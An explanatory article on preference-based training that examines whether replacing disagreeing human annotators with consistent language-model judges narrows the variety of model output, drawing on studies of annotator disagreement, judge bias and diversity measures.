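# Consistent Model Judges, Disagreeing Human Annotators and the Variety of Language-Model Output

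## How preference labels train a model, and why consistent labels might narrow it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answer is better. Before RLHF, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluent prose but doesn't make it reliably helpful. People then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to write the sort of answer people picked. Each recorded pick is a preference label, and the person who gives it, usually for pay, is an annotator. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

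People disagree about these comparisons, and the same person may choose differently the second time. Developers now use a model judge for much of the labelling, which is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. A single model judge mostly makes the same choice when it repeats a comparison. That consistency is convenient, but a model trained on one consistent judge's labels could end up writing a narrower range of things than a model trained on labels from many people.

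### From one label to a trained model

For example, the model being trained is given the prompt "Write a four-line birthday poem for a friend" and writes two poems, one comic and one tender. This model is usually called the policy, because what matters about it is the probability it gives to each possible answer. It has normally already been trained to imitate example answers.

An annotator reads both poems and picks the tender one. They may also rate how strong their preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training, so weak and strong preferences get the same label. The label also shows only that the annotator preferred the tender poem to this comic one, so the tender poem may still be bad.

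The label can now reach the policy by three routes.

The simplest method is fine-tuning on winners. Developers train the policy to reproduce only the winning poem, as if an expert had written it. With more than two candidates, this becomes best-of-n selection, in which developers sample n answers, score them all, and keep the top one.

Another method, the one that gave RLHF its name, uses a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual construction in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. They then train this reward model on a large set of labelled pairs until the answers annotators picked tend to score higher than the alternatives. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one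 answer is preferred. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Left to itself, that last step would push the policy towards any oddity that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model).

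The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The policy that solves this problem exactly gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

When the penalty is weak, a small but consistent difference in score can produce a very large difference in output. Suppose the starting model writes comic and tender poems equally often, and the reward model scores every tender poem one point higher. With β at 1, the odds of a tender poem rise to about 2.7 to 1, so comic poems still make up 27% of the output. With β at 0.1, the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1, and almost no comic poems remain. A real training run may not reach this optimum, but it would push the output in the same direction.

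Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It uses the same solution in reverse, calculating the rewards from the policy instead of the policy from the rewards. Up to a constant shared by all answers to the prompt, an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so the policy's probabilities can be used in place of scores. Training on the labelled pairs raises this ratio for the tender poem relative to the comic one. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO still assumes, as the reward model does, that one hidden score per answer explains everyone's choices.

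### Putting a model judge in the annotator's place

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, but a model judge provides the labels. The name comes from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic on "constitutional AI", in which a model compared answers using written principles.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes in full how such a judge produces a label. The prompt contained instructions, a text, two candidate summaries, and an unfinished line where the judge was to give the preferred one. The judge first wrote out its reasons. The researchers then measured the probabilities that it would continue with "1" or "2". Because the order of the candidates affects a judge's preference, they repeated the process with the order reversed and averaged the two results.

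The judge wrote its reasons at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, so asking again gives essentially the same verdict. But the label was a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model trained on those numbers. A consistent judge's label can therefore still show that a choice was close, if the developers keep the probabilities. Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model and having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning.

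The obvious reason to switch from human annotators to model judges is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label cost about $0.06 from a judge and $0.67 from an annotator. The gap has since grown. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of a label from a capable model at less than one cent. Judges are also faster. Lambert says a typical contract for human preference data runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. A small contract costs around $500,000, and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels goes into their latest models, but Lambert reports that those companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

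The case for model judges rests on how well they agree with people as well as on their low cost. Lee and colleagues found that their best judge matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, compared with an earlier estimate that people agree with one another on 73–77% of such pairs. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotator was highly confident. On helpful dialogue, the best judge matched the human label 69% of the time.

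Later papers report similar results on other tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that decided whether answers broke a given rule matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators matched each other. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time.

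These figures are good evidence that a judge gives the usual human answer, but poor evidence that it reproduces the spread of human answers. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the tender poem and 30% the comic one. Two annotators drawn at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A judge that picks the tender poem every time agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time. It beats the human rate of agreement because it never picks the minority's choice. Comparing the judge with the majority verdict would raise its score to 100%. The short-story researchers found a similar effect on their more subjective measures, where the judge agreed with the pooled human verdict slightly more than individual people agreed with each other. They attributed this to the pooling.

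### Measuring the variety of output

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) measures two kinds of output variety. Variety for one prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same request repeatedly, and variety across prompts is how much they differ when the requests differ. A model can have one kind without much of the other. For example, a model might write the same birthday poem every time it is asked about a particular friend, but a very different poem for each friend. It has no variety for one prompt but plenty across prompts. Another model might offer a comic, a tender, a nostalgic and a riddling poem to anyone who asks, and use the same four styles for wedding toasts and farewell cards. It has decent variety for any one prompt but very little more across all of them.

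A convenient way to put a number on either is the effective number, which ecologists use to count species. Take the share of each kind, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the total. The result, as *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains, is how many equally common kinds would give the same diversity. Say the starting model's birthday poems are 40% tender, 30% comic, 20% nostalgic and 10% riddles:

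1 / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3

After training, suppose 85% are tender and the other kinds have 5% each:

1 / (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²) = 1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4

All four kinds still exist, so a plain count is unchanged, but someone who asks for a few poems will mostly get tender ones. The sum of squares is also the chance that two poems drawn at random are of the same kind. This is the same calculation used for agreement between annotators, and a 70–30 split among people amounts to about 1.7 effective opinions.

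The number depends on what counts as a kind. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, avoided fixed categories by using a related measure, the Vendi Score, which is based on how similar the answers are in meaning. They drew 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an openly released family of models. The average fell from about 3.4 effective answers before the further training to about 1.8 after it. On story prompts, one line of models used a much wider range of phrases after this training than before it, even though the stories had become more alike in meaning, so counting distinct phrases would have shown an increase in variety.

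Some of the decline in variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. To separate this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. They found that 83% of the decline remained on a test of following exact instructions, compared with 38% on short programming problems, where the rest came from the model writing fewer wrong programs.

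### The argument in four premises

The case that consistent judges narrow a model's output goes like this:

1. A model judge's labels vary less than people's labels do.
2. Some of the variation among people is differing taste, and not error.
3. That variation survives the training process, so a model trained on people's labels inherits part of it.
4. Removing it, by replacing the annotators with a judge, therefore leaves the trained model with less varied output.

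None of these is absurd, and they are easy to confuse. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" while a model judge's data is "low-noise and high-bias". Readers will welcome less noise if they take "noise" to mean carelessness, but not if they take it to mean a minority of people who really do like comic poems.

Researchers can test whether judges vary less than people by collecting repeated judgments of the same pair. They can show the pair to several annotators, show it to the same annotator again weeks later, and give it to the same judge many times with the order swapped or the instructions reworded. Measuring agreement between judge and annotators can't answer this question, for the reason given in the 70–30 example.

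Taste and error are harder to separate, because a single label looks the same either way. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways annotators differ, and only values are plainly a matter of taste. If the person who picked the comic poem picks comic poems again next month, and if such choices correlate with personal characteristics, carelessness explains little of the preference. PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated answers from 21 models, records enough about each participant to look for such patterns.

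The claim that human variation survives training is partly mathematical, because one can work out what each of the three routes does with a 70–30 split in the labels. One can then check the result against reward models and policies trained on divided labels. The claim is open to doubt because the standard reward model gives each answer one score and, as Liu and colleagues note, treats all annotators as if they shared the same preferences. If training removes the disagreement anyway, a judge that never disagrees removes no variation that human labels would have preserved.

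Showing that consistent labels narrow a model's output requires comparing how varied the answers are after training runs that differ only in who or what gave the labels. Finding that a judge-trained model is narrower than its starting point would not be enough, because training on human labels can narrow a model too. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk's group found that RLHF reduces variety both for one prompt and across prompts. The other training data also matter. Two lines of Olmo 3 went through the same stages on different data, and after the first stage the variety of meaning was 62% below the starting model in one line and 38% below in the other. The closest to a controlled test is AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulation of the whole process whose designers deliberately gave their model judges some of the variability of human annotators.

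## How much people and model judges vary, and how much of it is taste

The first two premises are that a model judge's labels vary less than people's and that part of the variation among people is taste. If either is wrong, the argument fails regardless of what happens in training. Researchers have measured both, but they use "consistent" to mean at least four different things, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

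### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose a judge picks the tender birthday poem over the comic one. It is repeatable if it picks the tender poem again when given exactly the same prompt. It agrees with others if other judges, or people, also pick the tender poem. It agrees with the majority if most people prefer the tender poem. It is robust if it still picks the tender poem when the two poems swap places, or when it must answer with a number instead of a sentence.

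A judge that always picks whichever poem comes first is perfectly repeatable but not at all robust. An annotator who loves comic poems may be both repeatable and robust, yet disagree with the majority every time. Developers tend to spread human labelling over many people but use a single model judge, so premise 1 in practice compares the judge's repeatability with the agreement among people. A large gap between the two doesn't mean that any individual annotator is inconsistent.

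### Three pools with the same 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of the labels for the two poems favor the tender one. At least three very different pools of annotators could have produced that split.

In a pool of coin-flippers, nobody has a real preference, but something trivial, such as the poems' position on the screen, leads them to pick the tender poem 60% of the time. In a pool with two camps, 60% of people always pick the tender poem and 40% always pick the comic one. In a pool with an unstated need, everyone thinks the tender poem is right for a friend who has had a hard year and the comic one is right for any other friend. The prompt doesn't specify what sort of year the friend has had, so annotators picture a friend each time they read it, and 60% of the time they picture one who has had a hard year.

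Two annotators drawn at random agree 52% of the time in all three pools (0.6² + 0.4²), so the agreement rate doesn't distinguish them. To tell the pools apart, researchers can ask the same person again or add the missing detail to the prompt.

| Pool | Two people agree | One person repeats their choice | Two people agree once the prompt describes the friend's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 52% | 52% | 52% |
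| Two camps | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Unstated need | 52% | 52% | 100% |

The best model also differs between the pools. With coin-flippers, a model loses nothing by always writing the tender poem. With two camps, always writing it disappoints 40% of users. With an unstated need, the model should write tender poems for some prompts and comic ones for others, or ask about the friend. Giving random answers to the same prompt would not help.

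Asking people again also gives a way to put a number on stable preference. Let B be the rate at which two different people agree, and S the rate at which one person agrees with their own earlier choice, provided they don't simply remember it. The share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between people is then

(S − B) / (1 − B).

This works because, if each person has their own fixed probability of picking the tender poem, S − B is twice the variance of that probability across people, and 1 − B is twice the variance of the labels. The share is 0 for the coin-flippers and 1 for the two camps. It would be one half if people agreed with one another 52% of the time and with themselves 76% of the time. The share can be misleading when the prompt is vague, though. People with an unstated need look like coin-flippers if they picture a new friend each time, and like two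 camps if each always pictures the same friend.

### The reasons people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual labels in two datasets of answers, mostly to real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with each answer scored from 1 to 5 by three to five annotators. The paper counts a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, which is hard to explain by indifference.

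The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten types. A pair can have several causes, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
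| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Only errors and broken output are clearly a matter of right and wrong, and even then two people may notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. Most of the other causes of disagreement are matters of fairly ordinary taste. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and annotators split over which answer was better. Prompts with more than one reading account for about a fifth of cases. When one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one model described itself as a database server, and another displayed a command prompt and waited for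 input.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotators' mistakes, but their table shows only that the answers differed in ways people could disagree about. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and did not ask the annotators to choose again, so we don't know whether the same disagreements would recur. Two answers from different models nearly always differ in length, so length could seem to explain a disagreement even if the annotators had chosen at random. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other when sorting the disagreements by cause, with a kappa just under 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

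### When people disagree with themselves

Some people score nearly identical exchanges very differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such self-contradiction in two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of those cases (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median participant had conflicts on 56% of their own pairs, so the people who contributed the most pairs must have been far more consistent than the rest.

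In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. In three pairs of prompts, both prompts meant the same thing, yet the same person's scores were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another. Across all seven pairs, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) showed a gap of at least 15 points, but that figure overstates how inconsistent people were, because in the other four pairs one prompt really was more harmful.

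In the 44 clearest cases, a PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to exactly the same prompt and answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand and attributed 25 to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, where someone has no opinion but answers because the form requires it. One participant scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four conflicts looked like misreadings of the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

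With non-attitudes, annotators are in effect flipping a coin. Constructed preferences are closer to the unstated need, except that the annotator's frame of mind varies rather than the imagined friend. Both are reasons not to treat all human disagreement as taste. But the 44 cases are all conflicts, so they illustrate inconsistency without showing how common it is. A person's scores can also change without changing which answer they choose. Someone who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 another may prefer it both times to a rival they would score at 30. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably rest on stable preferences.

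Inconsistency can also skew the combined ratings rather than simply averaging out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of that gap could be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Personal characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

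Even when annotators are perfectly self-consistent, their disagreements may not reflect differences in taste. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" will reliably disagree with one who reads it as "comforting". Asking both again would make them seem to have different tastes, although clearer instructions might eliminate the disagreement.

### Experts and crowdworkers

If taste explains much of the disagreement, some of it might depend on the kind of person giving the label. MultiPref allows a partial check, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Even on those pairs, the crowdworkers and experts gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions on which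 both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave verdicts, the corresponding figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

Chance alone could produce the 9.2%, so it doesn't show that experts and the crowd differ in taste. Suppose all four annotators came from a single pool and each had an 80% chance of choosing the more popular answer in every comparison. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd annotators did too, the two groups would still choose opposite winners about 11% of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.04, divided by 0.68²). Jha's result does show that two annotators who agree are a poor guide to what two others will choose.

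Expert and crowd labels disagreed about as often when the two competing models were far apart in overall quality as when they were close. Jha sorted the pairs by this gap and found that the labels differed on 48% of pairs between closely matched models and 51% of pairs between widely separated ones. The labeling rule assigned a group a label even when its two annotators disagreed, as the two experts did on 50.1% of pairs.

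None of this changed the ranking of the six models in either dataset, because disagreements in opposite directions mostly cancel out when averaged. But a ranking of only six models is less likely to change than a longer one. Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching between experts and crowdworkers would change a ranking of ten models.

The choice of annotators also affects how good a judge appears. In Jha's comparison, all three model judges matched the crowd majority more often than the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges may share the crowd's preferences, or the experts' majority may be noisier.

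### How steady a judge is

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that models vary less than people, though its task differs slightly from choosing between two answers. People and models guessed what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. The correct percentages came from separate members of each group, who had said whether they themselves found each of the 120 comments toxic. Single guesses from models varied much less than single guesses from people and were more accurate for every group.

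For comments rated by women, one guess from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts. This comparison favors the model, because it could guess 60% while each woman could only answer yes or no. The people who guessed percentages didn't have this limitation, and their guesses still varied far more than the models' did.

The human variance, though, is the spread across different people, while the model variance is the spread across repeated answers from one model. Amin and colleagues also ran most of the models at a low temperature, 0.3, which reduces variation. But raising the temperature changed the error only modestly, so the low temperature probably isn't the main reason for the models' low variance.

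Post-training, the stage that includes RLHF and similar methods, seems to matter more. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a model from Google, variance fell from about 0.033 before post-training to about 0.001 after it, which means a typical guess went from about 18 percentage points away from the model's average to about 3. The average became less accurate, with its error rising from about 1 point to about 10. The 14-billion-parameter version of Ministral 3 changed in the same way. A judge's consistency therefore comes partly from the same kind of training whose effect on variety is in question.

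A change of setup can make the same sort of judge look very inconsistent. Jha gave three openly available 2026 models 2,500 MultiPref pairs each, with the answers in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed the winner on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs for the three judges. In a separate test, Jha kept the prompt, temperature and random seed fixed and changed only the output format, from a small structured record to a bare digit. The judge gave the same verdict in both formats on 47.2% of 500 pairs.

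This result mostly doesn't contradict premise 1, because the change of format shifted the verdicts in one direction rather than scattering them. When the new format changed the winner, the judge moved from answer A to answer B 146 times and from B to A only 3 times. A developer normally picks one format and keeps it for the whole dataset, so the labels within a training run remain consistent, although which answer wins can depend on an arbitrary choice of format.

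Answer order can add variation within a run, because developers may shuffle it. If a judge reverses its verdict on 44.6% of pairs when the answers are swapped, a random order makes its verdicts on those pairs effectively random. Ignoring ties, it would repeat its own label about 78% of the time, and the judge with the fewest reversals would do so about 88% of the time. This extra variation reflects only which answer came first, and averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes it.

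### What judges do when people are divided

A judge that gives the same verdict every time could still reflect human disagreement if it called a tie whenever people were split. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a widely used judging prompt that allows ties. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed about which answer was better and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. The figure dropped to 42.6% for pairs that most annotators had called equal. The judge was therefore no more likely to call a tie when annotators disagreed than when they agreed on a winner.

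The pattern was less clear on HelpSteer2. The judge named a winner for 57.3% of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 64.6% of pairs on which they agreed, which is some sign of caution. But the rate rose back to 65.0% for pairs with strong preferences on each side.

The judge also tended to resolve similar disputes the same way. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge favored the response that answered in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When both models refused, it usually favored a refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score two sensible kinds of response to ambiguous prompts. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94. Asking is often the best response to an unstated need, so this judge's labels would discourage a useful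 way of dealing with disagreement.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decisiveness in five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers collected about 900 questions that tend to divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models often stayed neutral when they answered the questions themselves and could choose "debatable". They were much more likely to pick a winner when they compared a short argument for each side, although they could call a tie. Where the researchers knew how people had split on a question, the more decisive judges matched that split less well.

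A judge may pick one of two arguments because it is better written, without agreeing with its side of the question. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges mostly responded to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. But a preference label also records only which answer won, not why, so a model trained on it learns from the stance the winning answer takes as well as from its prose.

Most datasets have too few annotators per item to show how evenly people are split. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers and 25 people rate each of 750 single answers. All the answers were responses to open-ended requests. The researchers had also found that different models answer such requests in much the same way. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly called it a river or a weaver. People's judgments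 of the answers varied much more. On some pairs, the 25 annotators split almost evenly among all the available verdicts.

Jiang and colleagues then scored the answers with 4 judges, 6 reward models, and the probability that each of 56 language models assigned to them. All three kinds of score tracked the average human rating less closely on answers that divided the annotators and on answers of similar quality. Some of this drop was inevitable, because when answers have similar average ratings, there is little variation for a score to track and chance errors in the averages matter more. Checking how well half of the annotators predict the other half on the same answers would separate this effect from a real weakness in the judges. Still, a judge's overall agreement with people is not a reliable guide to how well it scores contested answers.

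Even when a model judge picks a winner, its probabilities might show that people would disagree about the choice. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* by comparing the spread of a judge's probabilities with the spread of human verdicts on 961 items from MT-Bench. For GPT-4o, the link was positive but weak, with a rank correlation between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the method. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the items by the judge's uncertainty gave the same order as ranking them by human disagreement.

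On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, the correlation between GPT-4o's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 for ratings of helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence, and about zero for complexity and verbosity. The verbosity result weakens the case for using a judge's uncertainty as a stand-in for human disagreement, because length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, since rating how wordy an answer is differs from saying whether one likes its length.

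Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict removes most of the uncertainty. When GPT-4o chose between MT-Bench answers, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.114 without written reasoning and 0.012 with it. Keeping a judge's probabilities can in principle reveal a close call, but it rarely does when the judge has already reasoned its way to a conclusion.

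Amin and colleagues also noticed that, in the toxicity task, models that reasoned at length tended to stop estimating how a group would react and start applying a definition of toxicity. One model estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment attacking men toxic, on the grounds that it didn't target them, but the true figure was 89%.

The toxicity task suggests that it would be better to ask judges what share of people would prefer the tender poem. A model can answer "60%" every time, which is both consistent and informative. However, models may be better at estimating the overall share than at predicting who holds which view. Amin and colleagues tested whether guesses captured the differences between men's and non-binary people's reactions. Guesses by people from those groups had a correlation of 0.31 with the real differences, compared with less than 0.08 for three of the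 reasoning models.

### How far the two premises hold

Premise 1 holds for the usual setup, in which a single judge uses a fixed prompt and format and its results are averaged over both answer orders. The size of the gap between judges and people is less certain, because the most direct comparison here concerns guesses about toxicity, not choices between answers. AlpacaFarm did measure the variance of preference labels. Shuffling the answer order would narrow the gap, but only by adding variation unrelated to taste.

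Premise 2 holds in part, but these datasets can't show how much of the variation is stable preference. The formula for stable preference needs the same people to choose twice between the same answers. MultiPref and the labels from *Artificial Hivemind* show how different people choose, while the repeated items in PRISM show how one person's scores change. In more than a tenth of pairs, some people strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, so the stable share is unlikely to be close to zero. It is also unlikely that all the variation is stable, because one person gave the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100.

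Many of the differences in taste seem to concern length and layout, so a judge that removed them might make answers more alike in form without making their ideas more alike. When people disagree because the prompt left something out, a model that copied their 60–40 split would give many users a poem they didn't want. The model would do better to learn what the split depends on.

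## When the judge picks the training examples directly

Fine-tuning on winning responses is the most direct way to train a policy on preferences. Lambert calls the best-of-n version rejection sampling and describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, and Meta's Llama 2 Chat both used it. A reward model usually chooses the winners, but a model judge or a person can too. Without a reward model, it is easy to trace what happens to people's disagreements.

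### Five ways to pick from four styles

Suppose a developer has thousands of requests for short poems, each with four equally good candidates: a tender poem, a comic one, a nostalgic one and a riddle. Among annotators, 40% like tender poems best, 30% comic poems, 20% nostalgic poems and 10% riddles. The table shows the training set that each way of picking produces.

| Who picks | Tender | Comic | Nostalgic | Riddle | Effective number |
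|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator per prompt | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.33 |
| Vote of three annotators | 44% | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3.10 |
| Vote of very many annotators | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Consistent judge | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.06 |
| Judge that picks at random a quarter of the time | 81% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 1.49 |

As premise 4 predicts, the consistent judge cuts the effective number from 3.33 to 1.06. But a large vote among human annotators produces an equally narrow training set. Tender poems win on every prompt, so the 60% of annotators who prefer something else have no effect on the training set. Human labels keep the variety here only because one person decides each prompt and different people decide different prompts.

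Collecting several labels per prompt is useful because a vote catches careless mistakes. Small votes also reduce variety only slightly in this example, because no style has a majority and three annotators often disagree (the table assumes they break ties at random). A hundred voters per prompt would lower the effective number of styles to about 1.3. It takes fewer voters to reduce variety when one style is well ahead. With two styles and a 70–30 split, a vote of three raises the leading style's share from 70% to 78% and lowers the effective number from 1.72 to 1.51.

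Averaging people's scores also merges them into a single number. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the simple use of mean scores to choose winners in HelpSteer. An average can favor a style that few people love if nobody dislikes it.

The judge in the last row prefers tender poems but picks at random on a quarter of prompts. Its set is more varied than the consistent judge's, but the extra variety doesn't reflect people's tastes. Comic poems and riddles each get 6%, although three times as many people prefer comic poems. Random picking also does harm when the candidates differ in quality. If one candidate in four were bad, this judge would put it in the training set on 6% of prompts. Annotators who choose carelessly add the same kind of variety, so some of the variety in a real human-picked set is probably no more useful than this judge's.

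### Different favorites for different prompts

A consistent judge may prefer different styles for different occasions. Suppose it always picks tender poems for birthdays, comic ones for weddings, nostalgic ones for farewells and riddles for party invitations, and each occasion makes up a quarter of the prompts. The effective number for the whole set is then 4.0, higher than the random annotators' 3.33. A researcher who measured variety only across prompts would miss that every birthday poem is tender.

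Automatic selection can also change which prompts stay in the training data. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model rate the prompts in five public preference datasets and a reward model score the answers, and they kept the pairs that did well on both. Reasoning tasks made up 5.8% of the filtered set, compared with 19.0% of TuluDPO, its main source. The mix of tasks in the other four datasets also contributed to this difference. The researchers later relaxed the quality threshold for some prompts, which helped raise the share of reasoning tasks to 9.2%. They did not measure how varied the answers were or compare the filter with human selection.

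### What the candidates leave out

The four-style example is generous to everyone who picks, because every style is always on offer. Real candidates are samples from a model, and a rare style may not turn up. If a style has probability p in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once among N candidates is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the model writes riddles 5% of the time. A set of four candidates then includes a riddle only 19% of the time, and a set of sixteen 56% of the time. With four candidates, the annotators who love riddles can rarely choose one, so riddles make up about 2% of the picks instead of 10%. *RefMix* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, uses this formula to explain why variety can keep falling. An output that doesn't appear among the candidates isn't directly reinforced in training, so it becomes rarer in the next batch.

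Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found large gaps of this kind in ordinary chatbot answers. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that reflected different values, including religious or traditional values, secular values, security and self-expression. For example, a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want an answer that draws on their faith or one that doesn't. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then sampled four answers per prompt from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of these sets of four included a traditional answer, and only 30% included one that stressed security. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help.

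The figures rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers changed the prompt to ask a model for four answers at once that represented diverse values. They also tried four ways of steering models towards each set of values, including fine-tuning on preferred answers. All four worked poorly with ordinary candidates, even those from 21 different models, and much better with the deliberately varied ones. Replacing a judge with human annotators would therefore achieve little on many prompts unless the developer also changed how the candidates were written.

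Training can also pick up habits from the candidate answers that nobody meant to select. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studied a perfectly consistent rule that always prefers the answer from the larger of two models. With one pair of Qwen models, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time. With another pair, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the preferred answers to math problems from the rejected ones by their formatting. DPO on data from single pairs gave worse benchmark scores than DPO on answers from many models ranked by a judge. Using answers from nine models without a judge recovered some of the difference for three of the four models trained. Because these are benchmark scores, they show that a narrow source of candidates can make training less effective, but not that it makes the output less varied.

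### From the selected set to the trained model

Fine-tuning scores the policy on how much probability it gives to each answer in the training set. If nothing in the prompt reveals which style the annotator picked, the policy gets the best score by matching the proportions in the data. A perfect learner would write tender poems 40% of the time after training on the random annotators' picks, and 97% of the time after training on the consistent judge's.

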